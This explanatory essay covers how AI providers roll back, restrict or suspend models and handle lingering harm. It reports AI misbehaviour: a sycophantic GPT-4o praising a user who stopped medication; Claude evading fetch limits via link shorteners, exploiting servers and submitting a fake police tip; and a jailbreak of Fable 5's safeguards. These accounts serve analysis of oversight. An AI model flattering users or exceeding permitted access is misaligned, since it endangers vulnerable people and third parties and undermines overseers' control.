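Exposure is a crude measure of harm, but it is good enough for comparing two ways of releasing the same model. It counts someone who asks for a recipe the same as someone who spends six hours discussing whether to stop taking their medication. It also doesn't reflect the new system prompt, which presumably made the model less harmful on Monday than on Saturday.

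### Would a smaller group have revealed the fault?

The 99 percent saving holds only if OpenAI would have found the fault just as quickly with 1 percent of its users. That is doubtful, because OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of people, and they liked it.

The A/B test measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product. Training had rewarded the model partly for getting thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to please people will tend to do well in a test of whether they are pleased, whatever else is wrong with it. Measuring the same things with 5 million people would have given the same wrong result more precisely.

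User complaints revealed the fault, but they might have gone unnoticed if the update had reached only 1 percent of users, or about five million people. Suppose that one user in 100,000 complains publicly about the update, and that ChatGPT normally attracts 1,000 complaints about its tone over the same few days. The full rollout adds 5,000 complaints, which would be hard to miss. A 1 percent rollout adds 50. The normal total would vary by about 32 from chance alone (the square root of 1,000), so a rise to 1,050 would look like ordinary variation.

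If the company can tell which version each complainant had, it can see that the 1 percent group, which would normally produce about 10 complaints, has produced 60. That increase is as hard to miss as the 5,000. A small rollout can therefore reveal a problem if somebody counts the group's complaints separately and knows what sort of complaint to look for.

A small group can also keep the new version for longer. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Leaving the update with 5 million people for four weeks would have produced 140 million user-days of exposure, 7 percent of the actual total. A longer trial would give people time to change their minds, since they may enjoy flattery on the first day but find it tiresome by the tenth.

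If a fault seriously hurts only one user in ten million, a group of 5 million will probably contain no cases, so a company that sees none has learned little. For such rare harms, it has to rely on tests designed to provoke them, or on restoring the earlier version quickly once they appear in the full population.

I suspect that a 1 percent stage, with complaints counted by version and a question about flattery, would have caught this fault within a week or two. OpenAI has since said that it will sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to try a model and comment on it. Volunteers know the model is new, so they are more likely to report that it seems strange, though they may not be typical users. Still, OpenAI's own testers noticed the fault first, when almost nobody had been exposed to the update.

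### Faults outside the weights

A provider can make a model worse without changing its weights. The model also depends on inference software, which loads the weights, passes each question to the right machines and turns the model's calculations into words. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic deployed a change to this software that damaged some answers from Claude Opus 4.1, then its newest large model. The company's notice, which Willison quotes, dates the problem from 17:30 UTC that day to 02:00 UTC on August 28, a period of 56.5 hours. Anthropic ended it by rolling back the software.

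Pinning a version would not have protected a customer from this fault, because the version number and weights had not changed. The rollback also took longer for some models. Anthropic later described a misconfiguration from the same date, apparently the same fault, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It affected Anthropic's two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4, a smaller model, until September 2.

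Another fault that summer suggests that small groups may not reveal a problem. From August 5, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to machines set up for a different purpose, which made the answers worse. Users complained, but the company had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual ones. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose sharply, but the company didn't immediately connect them with the change. It deployed a fix on September 4.

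So a fault that reached only 0.8 percent of requests went undiagnosed for more than three weeks. Those requests were affected by accident and lacked what makes a trial group useful, because nobody had chosen them or was comparing them with the rest. The fault was also unpleasant for the affected users, because the system tended to keep sending the same user to the same wrong machines.

Anthropic normally tries changes on small "canary" groups first and runs automated tests. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still be right. The company's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read users' conversations, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The slower detection may be justified, because these rules protect people from having strangers read their conversations.

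### Three slow reversals in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software. In spring 2026 its users complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three separate changes, none of which altered the weights:

| Change | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
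| Loss of earlier reasoning, through a bug | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The first change reduced how long the model thought before answering, because long waits had made the program look frozen. Users soon began to report that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic took longer to decide to reverse the change because it had made it on purpose, and it first tried to keep it by showing people more clearly how to turn the reasoning back up. Most people left the setting alone, and after hearing from more customers, the company restored the old default. Although the switch itself was trivial, the reversal took almost seven times as long as OpenAI's.

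Nolan reports that Anthropic's early statements suggested that little was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company denied that it hadn't been open about the faults. Whoever is right, a provider with good reasons for a change can easily interpret complaints as a failure to understand it. PPL had less room for this kind of interpretation at Susquehanna because it had written down beforehand what reading would force it to reduce power.

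The second change caused a problem that was hard to trace. Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. Two unrelated experiments hid the problem from engineers trying to reproduce it, and the engineers took more than a week to find the cause. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff were also using different builds of the program from the public's.

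Meanwhile, a user named Stella Laurenzo examined the records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. She found that the tool had begun to edit code sooner, after less research, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her analysis, but InfoQ judged that the symptoms matched closely. Outsiders who keep good records can evidently help detect such problems, at least in a product whose users are programmers.

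In the third change, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction telling the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and normally no more than 100 in its final response. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. During its investigation, the company ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and it immediately removed the instruction. Providers can quickly add or remove system prompt instructions, so a one-sentence change can easily fix a fault or introduce one.

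Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly. Any change that might make the model less capable will also roll out gradually and have a "soak period", something like a hold point, in which it runs for a while before going further. Anthropic also promised to have more of its staff use the same program as its customers.

The GPT‑4o update was embarrassing enough that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The Claude Code faults did less harm in any one conversation, which is partly why two of them lasted for weeks. A provider that handles obvious failures well may still expose users to a lot of harm from subtle ones over time.

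### Reversing a feature without a fault

Providers also reverse deployment steps for reasons other than a failed test. ChatGPT used to send some questions automatically to a slower model that reasons at greater length, when its software predicted that this might help. OpenAI announced in a release note dated December 11, 2025, that it was removing this automatic switching for people with free accounts or Go, a low-priced subscription, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. Those users would get the faster GPT‑5.2 Instant unless they asked for the slower model.

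Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes OpenAI's stated reason from the note, "to maximise choice". Gizmodo attributed the change to cost in its headline. Both could be true, since the faster model is cheaper to run and users can still choose the slower one. But when Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code and showed users how to raise it again, most never did. OpenAI's change probably meant that most free ChatGPT users got the slower model less often.

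## Partial reductions, full suspensions and who can order them

OpenAI reduced what free users got from ChatGPT, without withdrawing any model, when it stopped automatically sending their questions to its slower model. Providers can make similar partial reductions when a model is causing harm. These are the closest AI equivalent to lowering a reactor's power by a few percent, though each works against only some kinds of harm.

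### Five kinds of reduction

In their 2023 framework, O'Brien and colleagues called these measures "deployment corrections" and sorted them into five groups. They work only on hosted models.

| Reduction | Examples | What the provider needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Ban certain people, or admit only those on an approved list | A way to identify users, including those who reach the model through another company's product |
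| Limits on usage | Cap the number of prompts per hour, or the number of applications built on the model | A count of each customer's use, and a list of customers to exempt, such as emergency services |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter out dangerous answers, or stop customers from retraining the model | Filters that work, and a decision about what they should block |
| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web | Terms of use that allow this, and knowledge of what customers use the model for |
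| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power to its machines, or delete it | Substitutes for customers who can't safely go without it, and contracts that permit an interruption |

Limiting the use of an AI model reduces some harms much more than others, whereas lowering a reactor's power eases most of the strains on the plant at once. Suppose a company cuts its cap from 100 prompts an hour to 10. Someone using the model to mass-produce fake news articles can now make only a tenth as many from each account, but someone who wants instructions for making a dangerous virus may need only a few answers and will hardly notice the cap. O'Brien and colleagues suggest usage limits for the first kind of problem and output filters for the second. The provider therefore needs some idea of how the harm is happening to choose a small reduction that will help.

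The developer also needs to decide in advance what would make it act. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation of model until it has fixed the problem. Some measures have to be automatic. A filter, for example, would be useless if a manager had to read each answer first. For the rest, the company has to decide who can give the order. O'Brien and colleagues mention one way of sharing that authority, the cord on Toyota's production line that any worker can pull to stop the line.

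Shutting a model down can break the products that customers have built on it and drive those customers to a competitor. In some industries it could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues hope that companies will be more willing to act as a precaution if they have smaller measures available. But partial measures can fail. In another of their hypothetical cases, attackers use a leaked model to find ways around the filters on a stronger, hosted one. The host considers limiting access to approved customers, but realises that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it shuts the model off for everyone.

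### Blocking one action, or removing one permission

The smallest reduction affects a single action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check for models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI gives staff more time to respond. According to Fortune (2026), its monitoring tools alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that window. Both systems can act without a human decision, as a reactor's automatic trips do, and neither has to affect customers using a released model.

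A larger reduction removes a permission from every task of a certain kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude. It had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported that summer.

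*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This reduced the model's permissions but left the model and its weights unchanged, and staff could still test it offline. The link-shortening case suggests why a company might prefer this to adding another rule, because Claude had already found a way around the rules on fetching pages. However, offline tests reveal less about how a model will behave on real websites, which customers may well ask it to use. Engineers can build imitation sites, but a model may behave differently on them.

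OpenAI had made a broader reduction in August. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and planned to move development into isolated environments with restricted network access.

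Fortune (2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks and was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI had committed to stop at this threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. The threshold is somewhat like PPL's Level 1 limit at Susquehanna, except that OpenAI can change the framework without a regulator's approval.

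OpenAI then widened access in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company released the model to a limited set of organisations on September 3, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get it within days.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government forced a much larger reduction on Anthropic in June 2026. On June 9, the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic thought the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws made it too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. So Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that would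 use it to defend their software.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

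The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

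At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Under US export law's "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology counts as exporting it. So the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as, say, a German engineer in Chicago.

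The order was formally a limit on users, the first kind of reduction in the table. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check people's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived. OpenAI's rollback of GPT‑4o took about 24 hours, but Anthropic's job was simpler. Its older models were already running and stayed available, so it didn't have to load an earlier version before switching the new ones off.

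An approved list of customers would have been only a partial solution. A US bank on the list might employ hundreds of foreign nationals, whom it would have had to keep from using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that restrict access by nationality. Such controls would make a narrower suspension possible next time, but people would have to prove their nationality to use a chatbot, which is a heavy burden for a measure the company may never need.

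### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The government's case starts from Anthropic's own description of the model. If the underlying skills are too dangerous for the public, Fable 5 is acceptable only because of its safeguards, and Amazon got past some of them within days of the launch. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because they fell short of Mythos's level. On this view, the specific flaws Amazon's researchers found matter less than what a hostile state might get from the same model with a better technique.

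Officials also doubted that Anthropic would act unless forced. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the government would not have stepped in if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a senior official who called export controls "a last resort". Relations were already poor. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to Herrera and Nolan, one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic, however, said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Fortune (2026) also listed unauthorised Chinese access among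 the reported reasons for the order.

Anthropic objected the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the jailbreak as narrow because the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which is ordinary work for people who defend software. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws and that nobody had yet found a "universal" jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some jailbreaks and was relying on several layers of defence, including monitoring for misuse. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, AI companies would have to stop releasing new models.

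The company also objected to how the government had acted. The letter gave no specific details of the concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted them to use a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Several outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. These experts were better placed to judge the jailbreak than any intelligence the government had about who was trying to get access.

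Much of the disagreement is about how much one narrow jailbreak reveals about the remaining safeguards. Getting past one layer of defence on a borderline request is weak evidence that someone could get the model to plan a serious attack if the layers work separately, but it could be strong evidence if they share a weakness. Later testing supported Anthropic's view, since the company reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That joint work took two weeks, and the officials who gave the order did not have its results and could not have settled the question in a Friday afternoon.

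Unlike PPL and the NRC, the two sides had no agreed criterion for how serious a jailbreak had to be before a provider must withdraw a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first measure. A score alone doesn't determine whether to suspend a model, so the companies would still have to agree with governments on which scores require which reductions.

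### How access returned

Anthropic staff reached Washington by the Sunday after the suspension, but the first talks ended without agreement. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because its users were few and known.

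Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, which the company trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report and which blocked that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This in effect rolls back the model for a single request, and it may be the closest a provider has come to reducing power by a few percent.

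The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and this change widened that margin.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that people send Fable 5 ten million coding requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The old classifier blocks 95 percent of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The new one blocks 99 percent of the harmful requests and 2 percent of the harmless ones. The change stops 40 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 100,000 more harmless ones, or 2,500 for each additional harmful request. That could still be worthwhile if the harmful requests are dangerous enough, particularly because users whose harmless requests are blocked still get an answer from Opus 4.8. But programmers who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8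 couldn't do their work lost its help with the blocked requests and didn't regain it on July 1.

Anthropic promised designated government agencies expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that the agencies can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to share what it learns about serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government testing.

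### Who can order a reduction

The provider usually decides whether to reduce or suspend access to a model. Another company that runs the model on its own machines may also be able to cut off access, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on procedures with such partners beforehand.

The US Commerce Department issued the Fable 5 order under its power over exports. It used an "is-informed" letter, with which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, explained the procedure to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but such a letter doesn't need their formal approval, and no other agency reviewed this one. Kessler said the government based the letter on its own evaluation of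 the risks, not on a phone call.

This power works quickly, but it is an awkward way to deal with an unsafe model because it controls who may receive a technology. A company that could verify nationality might have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to use the jailbreak for harm. The legal basis is also in doubt. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Congress had not designed these powers for publicly available AI systems, especially ones that people use over a network without receiving the software. Courts have also sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech. The government and Anthropic settled the matter within three weeks, so the order is little help in predicting how a court would rule.

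The main alternative is a voluntary framework, which an executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to set up. Under it, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. At the hearing, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, questioned whether the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. That threat puts pressure on companies to take part in the voluntary scheme. Some members of Congress want a more direct power, and by August lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article posted by Congressman Ted Lieu's office.

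Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under *Article 93*, it may "request" that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Despite that wording, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as a power to require action, with withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

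The European Commission intends to start with technical discussions with companies, which *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls its "first tool of choice", and to use its formal powers only when these are not enough. Before requesting a measure, its AI Office may also open a structured dialogue, in which a provider can offer to reduce a risk and the Commission can make that commitment binding. A provider would then have far more chance to propose a partial reduction than Anthropic had on June 12.

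The dialogue is optional, however, so the Commission could act faster in an emergency. Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about risk across the EU. Oddly, the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model doesn't repeat that condition and requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate.

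## What remains after a hosted model is withdrawn

A hosted model stops producing new output when a company withdraws it, whether by choice or on a government's orders. The withdrawal doesn't change what people and other computers have already received from the model. Some effects of that earlier output are easy to find and fix. The company can't see others, and a few keep growing after the model is gone.

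### Advice that users have acted on

Users had access to OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o for up to five days before the company finished rolling it back. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples of what the model reportedly told them. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user said that after an hour of conversation, the model began insisting that they were a divine messenger.

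The rollback prevented more such answers, but it couldn't make anyone who had stopped their medication start again. The harm may also come well after the advice, since someone who stops a medicine in April may not fall ill until June.

OpenAI can't easily find these cases, because its records include what the chatbot wrote but usually not what the user did next. If one in a million of the roughly 2 billion user-days of exposure included encouragement to stop a prescribed medicine, there would be about 2,000 such conversations. If the company were willing to search users' private health conversations, software could probably find many of them, and staff could then contact the users. A warning would help anyone who hadn't yet acted on the advice or could still reverse their decision.

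A less intrusive repair would be to tell everyone who had used the update what was wrong with it. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI informed these users after the rollback. The company explained the fault on its website, but a user who believes they are a divine messenger probably wouldn't see the explanation there. A notice inside ChatGPT would have reached more users.

### The lawsuits over GPT‑4o

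Some users and families have gone to court. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a case in San Francisco involving GPT‑4o. A disabled man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he tried to kill himself.

Other suits make similar allegations about ChatGPT. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother claims that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' claim that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off her seizure medicine. Each suit is evidence about GPT‑4o only if the person concerned was using that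 model.

These are all allegations from complaints, which give one side's account. A court has to decide what the chatbot told each person, whether OpenAI was at fault, and whether the conversations caused the injury. Causation is especially hard to establish when someone was already ill, because it depends on what they would have done without the chatbot.

OpenAI has admitted only that the April update was sycophantic and that such behaviour can raise safety concerns. This doesn't establish that the model injured any particular person. GPT‑4o was also in use for months before and after the five days the update was live, so a suit over the model may concern conversations that the rollback could not have prevented.

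OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a related suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. This argument fits the GPT‑4o suits less well, because the injured person in those cases was usually the user and the complaint is about what the chatbot told them.

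After a New York Times investigation into users' delusions, an OpenAI spokeswoman quoted by Georgetown Law acknowledged that ChatGPT can feel more personal than earlier technologies, "especially for vulnerable individuals". She said the company was working to reduce the ways the chatbot might unintentionally reinforce negative behaviour.

If a plaintiff wins, the court can award damages. These can pay for treatment and lost earnings, but they can only compensate for a death.

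### Text and code already in use

Anything a model writes can leave the provider's computers within seconds. When Anthropic restored Claude Code's old reasoning setting in April 2026, customers kept the code it had written during the previous 34 days. Poor code often runs well enough at first, so a programmer might not notice a fault for months.

Finding faulty code that a withdrawn model wrote depends mostly on the customer's records. A team that records which version of a model wrote each change can pull up the changes from the affected weeks and have a person or a better model review them. Without such records, the team has to look through all its recent work or wait for something to break. The team can usually repair the faulty code, but this gets harder as programmers write other code that relies on it.

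Code can also spread beyond the customer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers tests in which Anthropic's models accidentally had internet access. In one, Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public library where programmers download ready-made code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Removing it prevented further downloads, but somebody still had to check and clean each of the 15 systems.

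Malicious users also keep what a model has made for them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious software and to rebuild the software if they had. Anthropic says it disrupted the group's activity. Losing access to Claude would hinder the rebuilding, at least until the group found another model. However, software already installed on a victim's computer could keep running, and the group would still have the data it had stolen.

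### Actions taken by agents

An agent can affect people who have never used the model or heard of it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask the public for information. Claude filled in and submitted the page's form for a real unsolved killing.

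Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Claude wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and then described seeing someone near a street named on the page. Anthropic had instructed Claude not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive", but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody there read it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The company took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

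Part of the delay came from the order of Anthropic's review. Novaknown reports that the company began reviewing old test records in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests, and left tests that seemed less risky until last. That order was sensible because some of the cybersecurity tests had led to real break-ins. The nine days are harder to defend. Anthropic said it informed the police as soon as it finished its technical review, but it had shut down the test on the day it found the tip. It could have warned the police then and sent the details later.

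Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. That is true of the tip, but only because the police department's spam filter caught it. Otherwise, detectives might have spent days on an invented sighting and given a family false hope.

Anthropic found other mistaken submissions. Its agents sent 20 visa applications through a State Department form, according to Novaknown, which was relaying a New York Times report. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. In another test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms but stop before the last step. Claude submitted the form by mistake several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

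Agents' actions are generally easier to find than the effects of advice, because software can record each step an agent takes, but there can be too many records for people to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the company's search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. A person reading one transcript a minute, day and night, would need more than 900 years to read them all. Companies therefore have to search with software, which may miss kinds of misbehaviour it wasn't set up to detect. A program looking for break-ins, for example, might miss a polite message to the police.

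This kind of search also depends on accurate records, and it would be much less reliable if an agent tried to conceal evidence of what it did. In its September 2026 assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that Claude had never tried to do this.

Repairing the effects of a model's action usually requires help from whoever was on the receiving end. Anthropic could stop its test without asking anyone, but only the police could remove the tip from their records. The repair is a small job at first but becomes much larger once somebody acts on the tip.

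### Memories carried into the next version

Many chatbots store notes about a user and read them at the start of later conversations. Suppose a flattering version records that a user is "a gifted inventor whose critics don't understand him". After the rollback, the older version reads this note as a fact about the user. It may praise his next invention too, even though its weights haven't changed. Something similar can happen if he continues an old conversation, because the model reads the withdrawn version's flattery before it answers.

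There is little evidence on whether memories saved under a withdrawn model affect the model that replaces it. After the GPT‑4o rollback, OpenAI reported that stored memories make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that they increase sycophancy broadly. It was describing memory in general and didn't report testing whether memories from the withdrawn update had affected the restored version. OpenAI could test this fairly easily by asking the restored model the same questions with and without memories from the days the update was live, then comparing the answers.

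The notes a withdrawn model saved about its users are the easiest residual effects for a provider to repair, because it controls the computers that hold them. If the provider stored each note with a date and a model version, it can find every note that the faulty version wrote. Deleting them all would also remove useful ones, such as a note that the user is allergic to peanuts, which the provider should probably leave unchanged. The provider could instead have another model rewrite the suspect notes, or show them to the user and ask which to keep.

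### Outputs used to train other models

Another company can use a hosted model's answers to train its own model, a method called distillation. The company sends the first model, the teacher, many questions and saves the answers, then trains a second model, the student, to produce similar ones. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In the simplest form, training makes the student more likely to write each word that the teacher wrote. Engineers measure its error on an answer as

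L = −Σ ln p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, wₜ is the teacher's word at position t, and p is the probability the student assigns to that word given the question and the preceding words. The sum covers every word in the answer. If the student assigns the teacher's next word a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.30 to the error. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. At 0.6, the word adds only 0.51. After millions of adjustments, the student can answer questions that were not in the training set.

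A company training a student model uses the teacher model's saved answers and doesn't need the teacher itself. If the teacher's provider shuts it down halfway through, the company can finish training on the answers it already has. The result is stored in the student's weights, which don't belong to the provider or sit on its computers, so ending access to the teacher doesn't remove it.

A shutdown does more damage to some other forms of distillation. During reinforcement learning, a company may use the teacher to grade the student's answers, and each new answer needs a new grade. Without the teacher, the company would need another grader, though it could train one on the grades it had saved.

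Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of training models on Claude's responses, in violation of Anthropic's terms. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's response.

| Company | Exchanges | Some of what it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, and marks for other models' answers |
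| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis and use of tools |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by agents |

In a later, larger case, Anthropic told two US senators in June 2026 that accounts linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The almost 25,000 accounts averaged about 26 exchanges each per day over those 45 days, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic says it detects distillation from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and large numbers of very similar requests.

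Withdrawing a model quickly may not prevent distillation. The Alibaba total averages 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, a model available for only five days, as the GPT‑4o update was, would yield 3.2 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic attributes to Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

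Banning the accounts has limited effect too. The companies reached Claude through services that resell access, which replaced each banned account with a new one. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic's September report also covers distillation, including a case that involved a model in the Fable or Mythos class, the company's most capable.

The student model may also lack the teacher's safeguards. A company that wants Claude's coding skill will collect examples of code and has little reason to collect refusals. The classifiers that check requests to Claude and its answers are separate systems, so a student doesn't acquire them by imitating the answers.

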